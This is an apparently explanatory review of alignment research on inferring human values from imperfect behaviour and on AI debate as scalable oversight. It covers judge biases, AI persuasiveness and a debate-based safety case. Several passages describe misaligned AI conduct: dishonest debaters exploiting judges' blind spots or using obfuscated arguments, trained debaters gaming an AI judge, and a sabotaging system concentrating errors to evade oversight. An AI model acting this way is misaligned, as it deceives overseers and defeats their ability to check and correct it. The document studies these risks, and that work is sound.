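*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality reduced accuracy far more than the irrationality did. Some irrationalities even made values easier to infer, provided that the learner accounted for them.

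### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that a learner can't discover a person's biases from behaviour alone, however much behaviour it observes. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what to do in every situation. The learner observes only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$, because a planner may output $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

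Suppose Alice types her password into Eve's fake page. She may want to keep her money and have mistaken the page for a real one. She may want Eve to have her money, in which case she acted sensibly. Or she may want nothing in particular and type her password whenever she sees a password box. Each explanation can be extended to fit everything else she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't justify dismissing the last two explanations, even though most people would find them contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Once a program describes Alice's policy, it takes very little extra code to add that she wants to do exactly what she does. A realistic account takes more code because it has to describe her values and biases separately. Any realistic account also has a counterpart of about the same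 length, in which Alice wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any explanation short.

A learner therefore needs assumptions about values or rationality that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some. If researchers could write those assumptions down, the impossibility result would no longer apply. In the menu example, a learner that knows the size of the bias recovers Alice's true preference.

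### How accurate the model has to be

Nobody expects a model of human behaviour to be perfect, so the effect of small errors matters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved two theorems with contrasting implications for this question. The paper represents the reward function as a list of numbers $\theta$ and measures the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero if the two agree.

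Hong and colleagues' negative theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any data set and any error $\varepsilon$, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than $\varepsilon$ in every situation and whose most likely actions are the ones in the data. The learner's squared error about her values is still more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing her behaviour at exactly the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, since ordinary biases don't depend on which actions a data set contains.

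The positive theorem requires the choice probabilities to be strongly log-concave in $\theta$. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes Alice less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must never make her more likely to pick vanilla again. With a constant $c$ for the strength of this property, true values $\theta^*$ and inferred values $\tilde\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence}.$$

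When the condition holds, halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. But in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including some with data from real people, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred values.

The constant $c$ can make the bound too weak to use. In the menu example, if the learner knows only that the difference in value lies between −2 and 2, $c$ is about 0.028 and the bound on the squared error is about 19, even though the squared error cannot exceed 16. If the bias were 0.15 instead of 1.5, the bound would be about 0.05, reasonably close to the true squared error of 0.02. The theorem therefore gives a stronger guarantee as an already good model improves, but may give no useful guarantee for a poor one.

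Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) give necessary and sufficient conditions for the errors that a behavioural model can tolerate. The results cover the three models in common use, including Boltzmann rationality. A guarantee can then rest on the assumption that people's behaviour stays within the tolerated range, which is much weaker than assuming that the model is right.

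Testing even this weaker assumption requires knowing what the participants want. An experimenter can know this by assigning them a goal, such as landing a spacecraft. But reward learning is most useful when nobody can write the goal down, and the test can't be done in those cases.

### What debate theorems assume about the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that are too hard for people to answer or check unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The proposers hope that it is easier for a system to refute a lie than to defend one.

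A debate can save the judge work in checking a long calculation. Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 steps of arithmetic lead to the answer 7. It has to state the result after step 512. If 7 is wrong, at least one half of the calculation contains an error, and the opponent picks a half that does. The debaters then split that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

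The theorems differ mainly in what they assume about the debaters. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the early results assume optimal play and unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, debate with cross-examination lets a polynomial-time judge decide any question in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters also run in polynomial time and the judge does less work than they do.

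These recursive debates are also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater gives a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this by giving the debaters different roles. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator only assigns each a probability. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator never has to locate the error. For the protocol to be useful, the answer must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't alter it. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but a correct claim may not be accepted.

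In all this work, the person's role is much simpler than the debaters'. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) states the usual assumption exactly. Human judgment is an oracle

$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\},$$

a fixed function that returns yes or no to each question written as a string of $n$ bits. Canetti and colleagues modelled people who solve puzzles in much the same way. The person never tires, and never answers differently because a debater phrased the question cleverly, unless the phrasing counts as part of the question.

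The oracle gives the answer a human would give, whether or not it is true. A debate theorem can therefore show only that a short debate reaches the same result as a vastly longer procedure in which people judge every possible line of argument. The claim that the longer procedure gives correct results is a separate assumption about people.

A judge with a small error rate may still be exploitable. Suppose the judge gets ten of the 1,024 steps wrong. A debater that puts its error in a random step escapes about 1% of the time, while one that knows which steps the judge gets wrong can try to use one of them every time. Attackers who forge key fingerprints gain in the same way by choosing where the mismatch goes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge may need to inspect only a few bits of a debate transcript. This saves expensive human time, but it also makes the result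 depend on very few human judgments.

### Judges facing a skilled opponent

Researchers have begun to measure how people judge debates between AI systems. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. One AI system accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but in most debates one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment.

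The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. Because each trick could favour either side, moving it from one debater to the other changed each debater's share of verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for single tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

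Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the manipulation swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the other. This selection brings the result closer to what a security analysis needs, since an adversary would also test attacks before using them, but it means the result doesn't estimate how much ordinary rhetoric matters. The study also had no group that judged the stories without a debate, so it doesn't show that people would do better without one.

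Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but each of the four stories used only one order, so the truth may have been easier to see in the two stories where the truthful side spoke first. Judges who could say afterwards which side had used a trick were less likely to have chosen that side than judges who could not (48% against 63%). Noticing a trick may protect people from it, or people may be more willing to call a side biased once they have rejected it.

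*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater was limited to 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

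The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but its final accuracy is less impressive. The percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges ending up right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started lower than the comparison group, so it had more room to improve. The nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

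Combining judges' verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's verdicts and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges gained little in most settings, and some got worse. The AI judges' results matter because a developer can't ask a person to judge every debate in training and may use an AI model of a human judge instead.

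Carro and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments, whose results depend largely on what the judge could see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone when judges and debaters had the same information. The same year, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat a single adviser under similar conditions. In the first experiments, by Parrish and colleagues in 2022, short debates didn't improve accuracy. Hiding a text from the judge favours the honest debater, who can quote passages that settle the question, but many research questions have no such text.

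In most of these experiments, the debaters had not trained against the particular people who judged them. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters did train against an AI judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems went up, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Experiments on persuasion suggest how skilled the judge's opponent could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral conversation. The AI systems moved opinions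 by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while professional fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence.

The advantage came mainly from quantity. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims (correlation of 0.05).

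These people had no opposing AI system to point out errors, and the questions had no agreed correct answers. The results therefore don't show how often a dishonest debater would win, but they undermine any assumption that a judge can spot false claims unaided. They also support strict length limits, such as the 100 words per turn in Carro and colleagues' debates.

Among people who answered again after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect debate, because training uses the judge's verdict as soon as she gives it.

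### Deception and what a person believes

A guarantee might instead promise that a system never deceives anyone. An obvious definition is that a system deceives Alice if it deliberately causes her to believe something false. An observer applying this definition needs a model of her beliefs as well as her values, but can't infer either separately from her actions.

Suppose Alice approves a payment that is worth £100 to her if genuine and costs her £900 if false. If she weighs the risk correctly, she approves only if she thinks the payment is at least 90% likely to be genuine. If she expects the bank to refund most of the loss, so that a false payment costs her only £100, 50% is enough. If she pressed OK without reading, we can't infer from her approval what she believed about the payment. The same click is therefore evidence of deception under one model of Alice but not under another. Asking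 her afterwards may not help, since the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell when they had heard false claims.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a related definition of manipulation that refers to values instead of beliefs. In their account, an agent manipulates someone if it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. But their impossibility result applies here too, because a person's behaviour alone doesn't show whether she was manipulated. If a countdown timer gets Alice to buy insurance, it has manipulated her if she values her money and panics under pressure, but it has helped her if she wants the insurance and always puts off buying it.

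Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so they don't need a belief model. This makes honesty easier to check, but they acknowledge that the definition allows statements that are true but misleading. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further problem that a debater can be honest and follow the rules but still disclose information in its arguments that it shouldn't.

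### Can a guarantee tolerate a fallible judge?

Supporters of debate don't claim that people are perfect judges. Buhl and colleagues, all affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. The system in their sketch would do AI research inside a company and be kept honest by training through debate. They write that getting good human input will be among the hardest parts, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind. Their sketch still shows how supporters would answer the objection that people make mistakes.

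One answer is that random errors cancel out over many training debates. This is correct if the errors really are random. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and err independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a shared bias lowers everyone's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. Buhl and colleagues therefore require a limit on systematic error only. Hilton and Irving state the difference formally in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. They model people as

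$$H: X \to \Delta Y,$$

where $X$ is the set of questions and $\Delta Y$ the set of probability distributions over answers. Unlike the fixed oracle, this model allows a person to answer the same question differently on different days, and repeated sampling can remove that noise. It can't remove an error that most people make.

Training may turn random-looking errors into systematic ones. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Three of its four authors also worked on the safety case, so this concern comes from supporters of the approach. There is some evidence that AI judges make one-sided errors. In 14 of 20 settings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judges' errors came from accepting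 wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones, though that share also depends on how many of the proposed answers were wrong.

A more practical answer is to measure and improve judges' accuracy. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematical problems. They concede that the results may not carry over to other questions, and that nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. The trials would also have to be repeated as the debaters improve, because more capable debaters may mislead judges who did well in earlier trials.

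Liu and colleagues propose checklists that make judges consider evidence and logic separately, as some courts have done, but they didn't test this. In their experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is promising, but people who had understood the story may have been more likely to mention the evidence. Filtering by confidence also raised accuracy in a pool of judgments from Carro and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% when they kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, though this discarded almost three quarters of them.

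Protocols can also keep certain questions away from the judge, much as passkeys spare users from having to read web addresses. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. But this requires knowing which claims those are, and the most dangerous biases may be ones that nobody has identified.

The remaining answer is to accept some errors and limit the damage they can do. In the safety case, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the system's actions may be wrong, and Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as possible. They argue that serious sabotage would take at least $Z$ bad actions. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in one run, $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $Z$ is 20. If errors occur independently, the chance of 20 or more in a run is about 0.3%.

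A system trying to cause harm would concentrate its errors. Over 100 runs of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 1% allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to fill an entire run. The safety case therefore depends on retraining the system often enough to keep the error rate low within each run, and on resetting its datacentre so that errors in separate runs can't add up. It also covers only low-stakes settings, in which a few bad actions can't do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues think this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous systems.
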